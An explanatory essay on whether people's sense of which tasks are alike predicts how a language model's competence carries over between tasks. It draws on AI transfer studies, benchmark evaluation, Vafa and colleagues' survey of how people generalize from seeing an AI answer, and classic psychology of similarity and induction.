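# Does human-perceived task similarity predict how AI competence transfers?

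## What would it take for human task similarity to predict AI competence?

Human-perceived task similarity is how alike people judge two tasks to be. A task here is a kind of problem with a way of scoring the answers, such as adding two-digit numbers or sorting product reviews into positive and negative. People rely on similarity whenever they see an AI system succeed at one task and conclude that it will succeed at a similar one. Whether they are right depends on how AI systems acquire their abilities, which need not match human ideas of which tasks are alike.

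A business owner who likes a chatbot's summaries of a few meetings might wonder whether to let it answer client emails too. The two jobs look similar, since both call for short, tidy prose about the same people and the same business. But a reply, unlike a summary, can commit the firm to something. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use a case of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* to argue that no ready-made test exists for the owner's emails, and that nobody could build one for every use. So the owner has to generalize, by a rule that Vafa et al. call the human generalization function.

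The guess can be wrong even when two questions look nearly identical. One question in their survey gave three soccer players' positions, had the players swap, and asked who ended up where. People who saw a correct answer grew more confident about a second question with the same players in different starting positions. Llama-2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, got the first question right and the second wrong.

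Newer models are uneven in subtler ways. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model covered all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick checked the result and found no major errors. Yet when Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident readings that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. Models also still make some simple mistakes. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A correct answer is therefore slightly unreliable evidence that a model will answer even the same question correctly again.

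A more capable model can be worse to use than a less capable one if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who judges the weaker model correctly gives it only arithmetic and never sees an error. If the same user decides that the stronger model is good at mathematics in general, they give it all three kinds of question, and it fails the single-variable calculus.

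People who evaluate AI systems face the owner's problem on a larger scale, because they rely mainly on a few benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers) to judge systems that have a great many uses. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes how a shared label can hide the difference between a benchmark and a real use. A benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a law firm performs "legal tasks", but the benchmark supplies the text that each question needs, while the firm needs someone to find the current law. A high score could mean that a system is good at legal reasoning or only that it is good at questions about supplied text, and more questions of the same type won't show which. Reynolds also cites vendors of legal-research tools who advertised them as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools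 drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

In Gans's (2026) *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, users meet an AI's weak regions more than a plain average suggests. Gans compares the AI's knowledge to pylons under a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Gans lays tasks out along a line and assumes that the answer to one carries information about its near neighbours. Whether people's sense of task similarity matches any such line is an empirical question.

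### How a language model acquires its abilities

A large language model is a program with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the longest stage, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and keep adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. They don't give it a list of tasks, and it learns translation or arithmetic to the extent that they help it predict text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, gives a small example of how predicting text can require doing a task. Bhatia writes out solutions to the 15 puzzle, which has sliding numbered tiles, as sentences in a tiny artificial language. A model that predicts the next word is in effect choosing the next move.

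Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand mathematics problems with worked solutions. The model learns to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, the attempts are scored, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can often do the scoring.

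Researchers usually report the effect of training in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A model that goes from 40% to 44% on a benchmark has gained 4 percentage points, or a tenth of its original score.

### Four claims in one question

"Does human similarity predict AI competence?" can mean at least four things.

- Training a model on one task improves it most on the tasks that people find similar (training transfer).
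- Across many models, the ones that do well on a task also tend to do well on the tasks that people find similar (co-occurrence of abilities).
- A model's internal activity is more alike on two tasks when people find the tasks alike.
- The training texts that bear on two tasks are more alike, or turn up together more often, when people find the tasks alike.

The business owner mostly needs the claim about co-occurrence, because the owner isn't going to train anything and only wants to know whether models that summarise well also write good emails. A developer who is choosing what to train on needs the claim about transfer. The claims about internal activity and training data matter more as possible explanations of why abilities co-occur when they do.

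The four are distinct, and one can easily hold without another. Co-occurrence, for example, doesn't require transfer. Bigger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on two tasks can rise together across models even if training on one would do nothing for the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Rankings agreed as strongly between benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks that share a label. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether commonsense scores predict performance on other language tasks. After controls for model size, model family and scores on tests of other things, none of the correlations in its extended analysis stayed significant, though for some tasks the commonsense scores still helped to predict results in held-out model families.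 A user can benefit from this general kind of co-occurrence, but task similarity adds little to the prediction, because seeing the model succeed at any hard task would have been about as informative.

Transfer can also happen without co-occurrence. If every model on the market scores 99% on both tasks, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate, but training a new model on either task might still help it with the other.

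Similarity between a model's internal representations predicts transfer only modestly. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) fine-tuned three models (126 to 550 million parameters) on one African language at a time and tested them on others. They compared the results with five measures of how similarly the models represented the languages. Three of the measures had an average correlation of about 0.4 with transfer. A fourth, which checks whether the same sentences are similar to each other in both languages, had a correlation of only 0.10. The study covers transfer between languages rather than tasks, and its models are very small by current standards. For tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that transfer had a correlation of 0.31 with similarity of internal activity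 and −0.05 with similarity of surface features, based on only ten trials per pair of tasks.

Transfer also doesn't require tasks to be deeply similar. Fine-tuning might only teach a model to reply with a single letter, and that alone could raise its score on every lettered multiple-choice test, whatever the subject.

Similarity in the training data can also fail to predict transfer. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.112 between the gains from fine-tuning and how close the training sets were in meaning to the tests, which is indistinguishable from chance. In mathematics, *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) found that problems on the same topic were more similar in wording than problems that call for the same approach, but transfer was greater between problems that call for the same approach. Training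 data can also combine tasks that people consider different. Programming forums put code next to explanations in ordinary English, so models are trained on both together, though most people would probably consider writing code and explaining things to be different kinds of task.

Training a model on one task can worsen its performance on another even when the two are obviously similar. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, lowered a model's score on Goat, a set of arithmetic problems.

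### A test, and what it can miss

The transfer claim is the easiest to quantify. Let h(i,j) be how similar people judge tasks i and j to be, from 0 to 1, and let g(i,j) be the gain on task j, in percentage points, from training on task i. Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the task pairs' ranks by h and their ranks by g, with tied values sharing their average rank. It is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Idris and colleagues prefer it to the ordinary correlation because it doesn't assume a straight-line relationship, a few extreme values can't dominate it, and someone choosing between source tasks wants a ranking.

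In an invented example with three tasks, people judge tasks 1 and 2 to be very similar, with h(1,2) = 0.9, and the other two pairs to be much less similar, with h(1,3) = 0.3 and h(2,3) = 0.2. Each pair yields two gains, one for each direction of training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Similarity h | Gain g | Rank of h | Rank of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 |
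| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |

If a researcher averages the two directions first, the gains become 5 for tasks 1 and 2, 3 for tasks 1 and 3, and 1.5 for tasks 2 and 3. The similarities have the same order, so the rank correlation is 1 and human judgement looks perfect.

With the directions kept separate, the rank correlation between similarity and gain is 8 divided by the square root of 16 × 17.5, or about 0.48. The 8 is the sum of the products of the paired ranks' deviations from the average rank of 3.5. The squared deviations add up to 16 for similarity and 17.5 for gain.

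Training on task 2 adds 8 points to task 1, while training on task 1 adds only 2 to task 2. A symmetric measure can't capture that difference because it gives the pair a single similarity score, here 0.9. With six different gains, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer could reach only about 0.96. One-way transfer also occurs in real models. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) reports results from fine-tuning nine open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training on each of the other tasks improved scores on a test of general knowledge, but training on general knowledge barely improved the other tasks.

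The averaged figure is valid, but it only measures whether similar tasks help each other on balance. A developer with one target task needs the directed figure. Changing how researchers question people may partly solve this. Similarity ratings and sorting exercises give one number per pair of tasks, but asking how likely an AI is to get one task right, given that it got the other right, gives two numbers, one for each direction, which can differ.

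The same method works for the other three claims if we replace g with the correlation between two tasks' scores across models, the closeness of internal activity, or the overlap in training data. These quantities are usually symmetric, so direction is less of a problem.

Pooling different models can also reverse a correlation. On a task of picking out names, Idris and colleagues found correlations between 0.37 and 0.60 within each of their three models, but −0.18 when they pooled all three, because the model with the highest average similarity had the lowest scores. Differences in model size could instead produce a correlation with no real link behind it. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) notes that, within most families, larger models both share more between languages internally and transfer better, so its analysis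 controls for size.

Pairs of tasks also overlap, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained a simple detector on a model's internal states for each of 25 tasks and tried it on all the others. Each task appears in 48 of the resulting 600 ordered pairs, so a single odd task can affect many of the results. A fair test has to shuffle the task names and recompute the correlation each time, instead of shuffling the 600 results as if they were independent. The invented example does badly on this test because its three tasks allow only six ways of assigning the names. One of the six gives a perfect averaged correlation however people judge the tasks' similarity, so chance alone would produce the example's correlation of 1 one time in six.

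## How do people generalize from one task or case to another?

Psychologists were studying generalization long before chatbots existed. Most of their experiments use tones, animals or numbers, but their theories are broad enough to cover a judgement such as "this chatbot is good at summaries, so it's probably good at emails". Psychologists disagree about what similarity is and how much of generalization it explains.

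### Distance, features and coverage

One theory treats similarity as closeness on a map. An experimenter trains a person or an animal to respond to one tone, say, then plays other tones and records how often the response carries over. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling places the tones as points, so that tones which produce similar responses lie close together. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, found that across many experiments of this kind the response falls off roughly exponentially with distance on the map:

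g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance and k sets how steep the fall is. Each step of the same length cuts the chance of a response by the same fraction, so if one step halves it, two steps cut it to a quarter and three to an eighth. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez found that when people made up names for unfamiliar objects, the chance that two objects got the same name also fell exponentially with how dissimilar they were.

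Shepard also derived the curve from first principles. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and is unharmed. The berry's natural kind fills a region of the map, but the animal doesn't know how large the region is or where in it this berry lies. A second berry is safe if it falls in the same region, and the closer it is to the first, the more of the possible regions contain both. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain that averaging over all the possible regions gives a nearly exponential curve under any reasonable assumption about their sizes. The curve is exactly exponential under the assumption that builds in the least prior information.

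Shepard's derivation assumes that natural selection has shaped perception so that natural kinds are not, on average, stretched in one direction or squeezed in one part of psychological space. This is plausible for natural kinds such as berries. But our ancestors never had to judge what a language model could do, so natural selection has not corrected people's sense of which tasks are similar for a model.

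Experience can still change which cases a learner generalizes to. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a simple network that learned about a row of 20 stimuli. After training on stimulus 10, its response fell off exponentially on either side. Rewarding a response to stimulus 12 added a second peak, and then withholding reward for stimulus 9 produced a sharp drop next to stimulus 10. The network generalized by similarity until feedback showed that a similar stimulus had a different outcome. Users of an AI system can learn in the same way if they notice its failures.

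On a map, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity doesn't behave like that, and proposed comparing lists of features instead:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

A and B are the features that a person attends to in a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term increases similarity for features that a and b share. The second reduces it for features that only a has, and the third for features that only b has. The weights θ, α and β vary with the task. When people are asked how similar a is to b, they attend mainly to a, so α is larger than β and a's distinctive features reduce similarity more than b's.

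Suppose the features that a and b share have a total weight of 5, the features only a has weigh 1, and the features only b has weigh 4, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of a to b is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, and the similarity of b to a is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6, so the plainer item, a, is more similar to b than b is to a.

Tversky tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated how similar the countries were, with each pair presented in opposite orders, and the ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. The effect also appeared in errors of perception. When letters flashed on a noisy screen, people wrongly judged a letter to be the same as a fuller standard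 letter that contained it (F against E, for example) 17.1% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4% of the time.

Even a simple similarity rating can give two numbers for a pair of tasks if the researcher asks about each direction separately. But the difference between those numbers may not show which task is better to train on. For example, people might rate proofreading as more like writing than writing is like proofreading only because writing is more familiar.

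Osherson, Smith, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-Based Induction*, studied inferences directly. Their participants judged arguments such as "robins have this property, therefore ostriches have it", where the property was biological and unfamiliar. One set of 36 arguments went from two species of mammal to horses, and another set of 45 went from three species to all mammals. In their similarity-coverage model, the strength of an argument is

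α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity here means the conclusion's similarity to the closest premise. Coverage is the average similarity of a category's members to the premises, where each member is compared with the premise closest to it. The category used is the smallest one that includes both the premises and the conclusion. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person.

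The model applies readily to skills. The business owner with the chatbot, for example, might have seen it summarise meetings well and wonder whether it can also write emails well. The smallest category containing both is writing tasks, which for simplicity has four members. In this example, with invented numbers, summarising has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to emails, 0.5 to translation and 0.3 to poems. Coverage is the average of these, or 0.65. With α = 0.6, the strength of the argument is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.74.

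Now the chatbot also writes a good poem. If poems are no more similar to emails or translation than summaries are, the similarity term stays the same, but coverage rises to 0.825 and the strength to 0.81. A second kind of summary would have added almost nothing, because it resembles the same tasks as the first.

If the chatbot does a long division correctly instead, the argument for emails gets weaker. The smallest category now has to include division, so it widens to something like mental skills, which also includes chess, map reading and drawing. With similarities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for those three, coverage falls to 0.5 and the strength to 0.68. Osherson and colleagues found that people do reason like this about animals. People judged "flies have this property, so bees do too" a better argument than "flies and orangutans have this property, so bees do too". An owner who followed the same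 pattern would trust the chatbot less with emails after watching it get a sum right, even though a correct sum is no evidence that it writes emails badly.

### Examples and hypotheses

What people count as similar can change as they see more examples. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* showed this with a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. Eight people saw one or four accepted numbers and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

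Which numbers people treated as similar to 16 depended on the other numbers they had seen with it. After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9, and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to certain and everything else close to impossible. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers of about that size, and their ratings fell below one half once a number was more than 2 or 3 outside the range.

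Tenenbaum explains all three patterns with Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs hypotheses by how probable they were beforehand and how well they account for the examples. Each hypothesis h is a set of numbers that the program might accept. The probability that a new number y belongs to the concept C, given the examples X, is

p(y∈C | X) = Σ p(y∈C | h) p(h | X)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. A hypothesis either contains y or doesn't, so the formula simply adds up the probabilities of those that do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis after the examples is proportional to its prior probability, p(h), times the probability of seeing those examples if it were true, p(X | h). If the program draws n examples at random from the concept, then

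p(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

for any hypothesis that contains all the examples, and 0 for the others, where |h| is the number of members. This is the size principle, by which smaller hypotheses gain on larger ones with every example that fits both.

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, "even numbers" (50 members) and "powers of two" (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and thinks them equally likely at first. After the learner sees 16, "powers of two" is 50/6, or about 8.3, times as probable as "even numbers", so the number 10 has about an 11% chance of belonging to the concept. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is 8.3 to the fourth power, or about 4,800, and the chance for 10 is about 0.02%. Real learners consider many more hypotheses. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reports that after seeing only 16, they rate even 64 only around 50% likely.

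With 5,083 hypotheses, the Bayesian model accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a version that used only the smallest consistent hypothesis accounted for 47%. Later data seem to support the size principle less strongly, but they still support averaging over hypotheses.

If we treat every hypothesis as a feature, the Bayesian formula becomes similar to Tversky's. The only features that count against generalizing from a known case to a new one are those that the known case has and the new one lacks. In Tversky's ratings, by contrast, when people judge how similar the new case is to the known one, features that only the new case has lower the rating more than features that only the known case has. The two asymmetries can therefore be opposite, so even directed similarity ratings can't replace asking people what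 they would infer.

For an AI system, the hypotheses would be sets of tasks that it can do. A good summary is consistent with the set "rewording text that someone supplies", which excludes writing most emails, and with the broader set "anything a competent assistant does", which includes it. If the owner sees many good summaries and nothing else, the size principle favours the narrower set. But this applies only if the examples are random draws from what the system can do. If the owner chose the tasks and then learned that the system could do them, every consistent hypothesis predicts the successes equally well, so more good summaries shouldn't favour the narrower set.

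### Language models in the number game

The same game can show whether language models generalize from examples as people do. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 sets of one to four numbers to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They asked it ten times about each number from 1 to 100 and compared the results with published answers from at least nine people per question. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

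People's answers were closer than o1-mini's to the predictions of a standard Bayesian model (0.36 versus 0.56, where lower is closer). The gap was widest with only one example, when o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With four examples, its answers were about as close to the predictions as people's. Another version of the model ignores prior probabilities and picks the single hypothesis under which the examples are most likely. Of the versions tested, it fit o1-mini best (0.42) and people worst (0.66). When Bazigaran and Sohn instead removed the size principle from the standard model, it fit people slightly better (0.33). GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B gave less systematic answers than o1-mini.

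Some of the difference may come from how the study averaged its data. The human figures pool yes-or-no answers from different people, so nine people who each have a firm but different rule in mind can produce a graded curve. The o1-mini figures pool ten runs of one model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogGym* that repeated answers from the same model hardly vary, so to compare the spread of answers, they asked each model to estimate the whole distribution.

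Their study is also much more current, covering 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. It tested them on 258 psychology experiments, including ones on concept learning, causal reasoning and moral judgement. Larger and newer models matched people's average answers better. Still, the best model accounted for only 59% of the variation in the text experiments, whereas the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. The models' match with human answers also improved much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and programming.

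These experiments test what a model concludes from examples in its prompt, not how training on one task changes its ability at another. But they show that two learners can draw different boundaries from the same few examples.

### Similar in what respect?

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, objected to using similarity as an explanation at all. Any two things have countless properties in common, so calling them similar is uninformative until we know which properties matter. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where they are going and who owns them. Which bags are alike depends entirely on which of these properties matter to the person comparing them.

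Similarity judgements were unstable in Tversky's experiments. When students chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% Hungary. The third country changed how students grouped the others, and so which features stood out. People can also judge one pair both more similar and more different than another. In one group, 67% judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group judged the two Germanys more different. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could find more similarities and more differences between them.

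It is hard to give a pair of tasks one similarity score, because how similar they seem may depend on the other tasks in the list. Translation and summarising may look alike in a list that also contains arithmetic, but quite different in a list of only language tasks.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner reply to Goodman in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). They grant that things are always similar in some particular respect, but argue that comparing two things helps to determine the relevant respects in regular ways. On this view, similarity is flexible but still meaningful, and researchers can measure it as long as people make the comparison in the same context in which they will use the answer.

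Which similarities people rely on also depends on the property they are generalizing. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, asked people about hawks, which are related to chickens but hunt like tigers. When the property was anatomical, such as having a liver with two chambers, people made stronger inferences from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks. The inference from tigers was stronger when the property was behavioural, such as preferring to feed at night. A single similarity score for each pair of animals can't explain both results. Doing a task well is also a property, and people may generalize "does it without factual errors" to different tasks than "does it in a pleasant style".

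In *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009) argue that how people generalize a property depends on their beliefs about what causes some cases to have it and others not. Each of their models combines a structure that links the cases with a process that distributes the property over that structure. For anatomy, the structure is a family tree, and species on nearby branches tend to share traits. For a disease, it is a food web, and infection passes from prey to predator, so sick salmon are better evidence that the bears that eat them are sick than the reverse. For properties such as having skin tough enough to resist a certain force, the structure is a line from weaker to stronger, and everything beyond some threshold has the property.

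The Bayesian method is the same in every case, and only the assumed structure changes. This answers Goodman's objection, because the theory of the property specifies the respects in which things count as similar. But the inference then depends on whether the theory is true. Someone who wrongly believes that a disease spreads by family resemblance will reach false conclusions about who is ill, even if they reason correctly from that belief.

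People have several such theories about skills. One is that skills lie on a line of difficulty, so anyone who can do a harder task can also do an easier one. This would explain the user's mistake about single-variable calculus in Vafa and colleagues' imaginary example. Another is that skills form a tree of school subjects, with algebra close to geometry and far from French.

Which tasks people see as similar also depends on how much they know. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Both groups sorted the problems by how similar the solutions would be, without solving them. The groups made about the same number of piles, between eight and nine on average, but put different problems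 together. Undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, so one pile might hold inclined planes and another springs. Doctoral students grouped them by the physical law needed to solve them, and would put a spring problem with an inclined plane problem if both called for conservation of energy.

In the textbook, objects and laws usually go together, so Chi and colleagues wrote more problems that separated them. Two problems might have nearly the same picture but need different laws. Less experienced people again sorted the problems by appearance, while more experienced people sorted them by law. The samples were very small, but the distinction between surface and structure is still used, including in the fine-tuning experiment that compared topic with approach in mathematics.

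"Human-perceived similarity" therefore covers at least two quite different measures. An expert's sorting should predict transfer better than a novice's when the learner solves problems the way experts do. But a model may use a different method, in which case the expert's sorting is as much a guess as the novice's.

### Does perceived similarity predict transfer in people?

If human judgements of similarity are useful, they should at least predict how people learn. Early evidence suggested that practice on one task does not spread widely to others. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The participants improved much less on the new figures than on those they had practised with. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded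 that practice carries over only as far as two tasks share identical elements, such as a habit or a fact that both require.

Thorndike and Woodworth's theory is hard to refute, because researchers can always look for a common element when transfer occurs and deny there was one when it doesn't. Under the theory, though, transfer doesn't depend on how similar two tasks look. Estimating the areas of rectangles and triangles looks like a single skill, but it may be several.

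Gick and Holyoak studied tasks that look different but have the same solution. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), they used a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of people find it without help.

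Some participants first read a story about a general who has to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so the general sends small groups along many roads to arrive together. About 30% of these participants solved the tumour puzzle, and about 75% did when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Most people could apply the story's solution once they thought of it, but it often didn't occur to them because armies and tumours are so different on the surface.

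Perceived similarity can predict human transfer because people have to notice that two problems are alike before they can apply what they know about one to the other. Training changes a language model's weights whether or not anything in the process resembles this noticing, so the human result gives no reason to expect perceived similarity to predict transfer in models.

In large reviews of training programmes, people improved mostly on tasks similar to the ones they had practised. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Practice in holding and manipulating information improved scores on similar memory tests, but it produced no convincing gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had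 also received some form of training. Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including music and video games. Far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those practised, was about zero after they corrected for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

School may be an exception. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) estimates that an additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. A year of school includes many activities, so the estimate is a poor test of whether any one of them transfers, but it suggests that broad training can have broad effects where narrow practice doesn't.

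For people, then, similarity is a fair guide to transfer between closely related tasks, and there is good reason to expect little transfer between very different ones. Even so, people who are good at one task tend to be good at unrelated tasks too. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared schoolchildren's standing in several subjects with their ability to tell musical pitches apart, and every correlation was positive. Classics and French had a correlation of 0.83. But pitch discrimination had a higher correlation with classics (0.66) than with music (0.40, the lowest in the table).

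Spearman's samples were small and the corrections to the figures are open to dispute, so the order of individual pairs deserves little weight. The general pattern, however, has held up extremely well. Carroll (1993), in *Human Cognitive Abilities*, reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and found a general factor along with narrower groupings, such as verbal and spatial ability. Almost any two mental tests correlate, and the narrower groupings show that similar tests correlate more than the general factor alone would produce. The similarity people perceive between tasks therefore has some success at predicting which abilities occur together in people.

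In people, therefore, abilities clearly occur together without much transfer between them. Those who are good at vocabulary tests tend to be good at mental rotation, but practising vocabulary won't improve mental rotation. Genes, health and schooling can affect both. Scores across language models also have a general factor, but its causes may be different, because developers don't differ from one another in the ways that families and schools do.

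People have a lifetime of experience with these human patterns, and it has probably influenced how they group tasks. Some groupings reflect the order in which schools teach things. Others reflect how people spend their time. For example, someone who can discuss contract law in detail has usually been to law school, where students also learn to look up whether a case is still good law. A language model can learn to discuss contract law from text alone, without ever looking up a case.

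## What do people infer about an AI from watching it do one task?

Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to test how seeing an AI answer one question changes what people expect of it on another. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any models, so respondents couldn't rely on a particular model's reputation.

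If b(x) is the first estimate for question x, and b(x | x′) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question x′, the change in belief is

Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

The human generalization function is the rule that produces b(x | x′).

The survey drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven of the tasks came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects from law to astronomy, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles chosen to be difficult for language models. For most pairs of questions picked at random, Δ was zero, so respondents didn't usually treat one right answer as a sign of general competence. Two random questions usually come from unrelated tasks, and few people would think that a fact about a TV sitcom has any bearing on arithmetic. Some respondents may also have left their estimate alone because that took the least effort.

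Random sampling would therefore have filled most of the survey with pairs that don't change anyone's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues instead ran it in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs change beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions and the rest from elsewhere, in case BERT had missed some that do. This gave them 18,480 examples. For a final test they collected at least eight responses to each of another 492 pairs and took the majority answer, which brought the total to 18,972. Beliefs changed for 43% of the test pairs, but that figure depends on how the researchers chose the pairs, so it doesn't show how often people generalize in ordinary use.

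### What changes people's minds

BERT predicted belief changes in the test pairs with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81. This means that if we randomly pick one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT has an 81% chance of giving the higher score to the one that did. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect predictor would get 1. A simple baseline that used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task had an AUC of 0.69.

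The difference between 0.69 and 0.81 suggests that people see connections that task labels don't capture. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism. But 0.81 may be higher than BERT would score on typical pairs, because Vafa and colleagues took the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of the ranking they had used to guide the survey, and such extreme pairs should be easier to tell apart. BERT also beat GPT-4, which had an AUC of 0.64, but GPT-4 had only ten examples in its prompt, while BERT was trained on all 18,480.

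People also generalize differently from failures than from successes. The simple baseline's AUC was 0.68 when the first answer was right but only 0.56 when it was wrong, so a shared subject predicts how people generalize fairly well after a success but poorly after a failure. People are also more likely to change their beliefs after a failure. On 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a belief change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

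In one example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would be unlikely to change people's beliefs about whether the AI could answer a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be much more likely to. One respondent explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". A similarity score for the two questions, even a directed one, can't capture this pattern because the score is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong. People seem to be judging how difficult the questions are as well as how alike they are.

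### Can a better model be worse to use?

A benchmark asks every model the same questions, whereas users choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of uses that go to question x when people have model f, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If people ask a better model harder questions, its accuracy in use can be lower than a weaker model's.

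Their proof that a stronger model can score lower than a weaker one assumes that the stronger model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. If users ask the stronger model only a question it fails, and the weaker model only a question it can answer, the stronger model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. Real users may not choose questions this way, so the proof doesn't show how often the problem arises.

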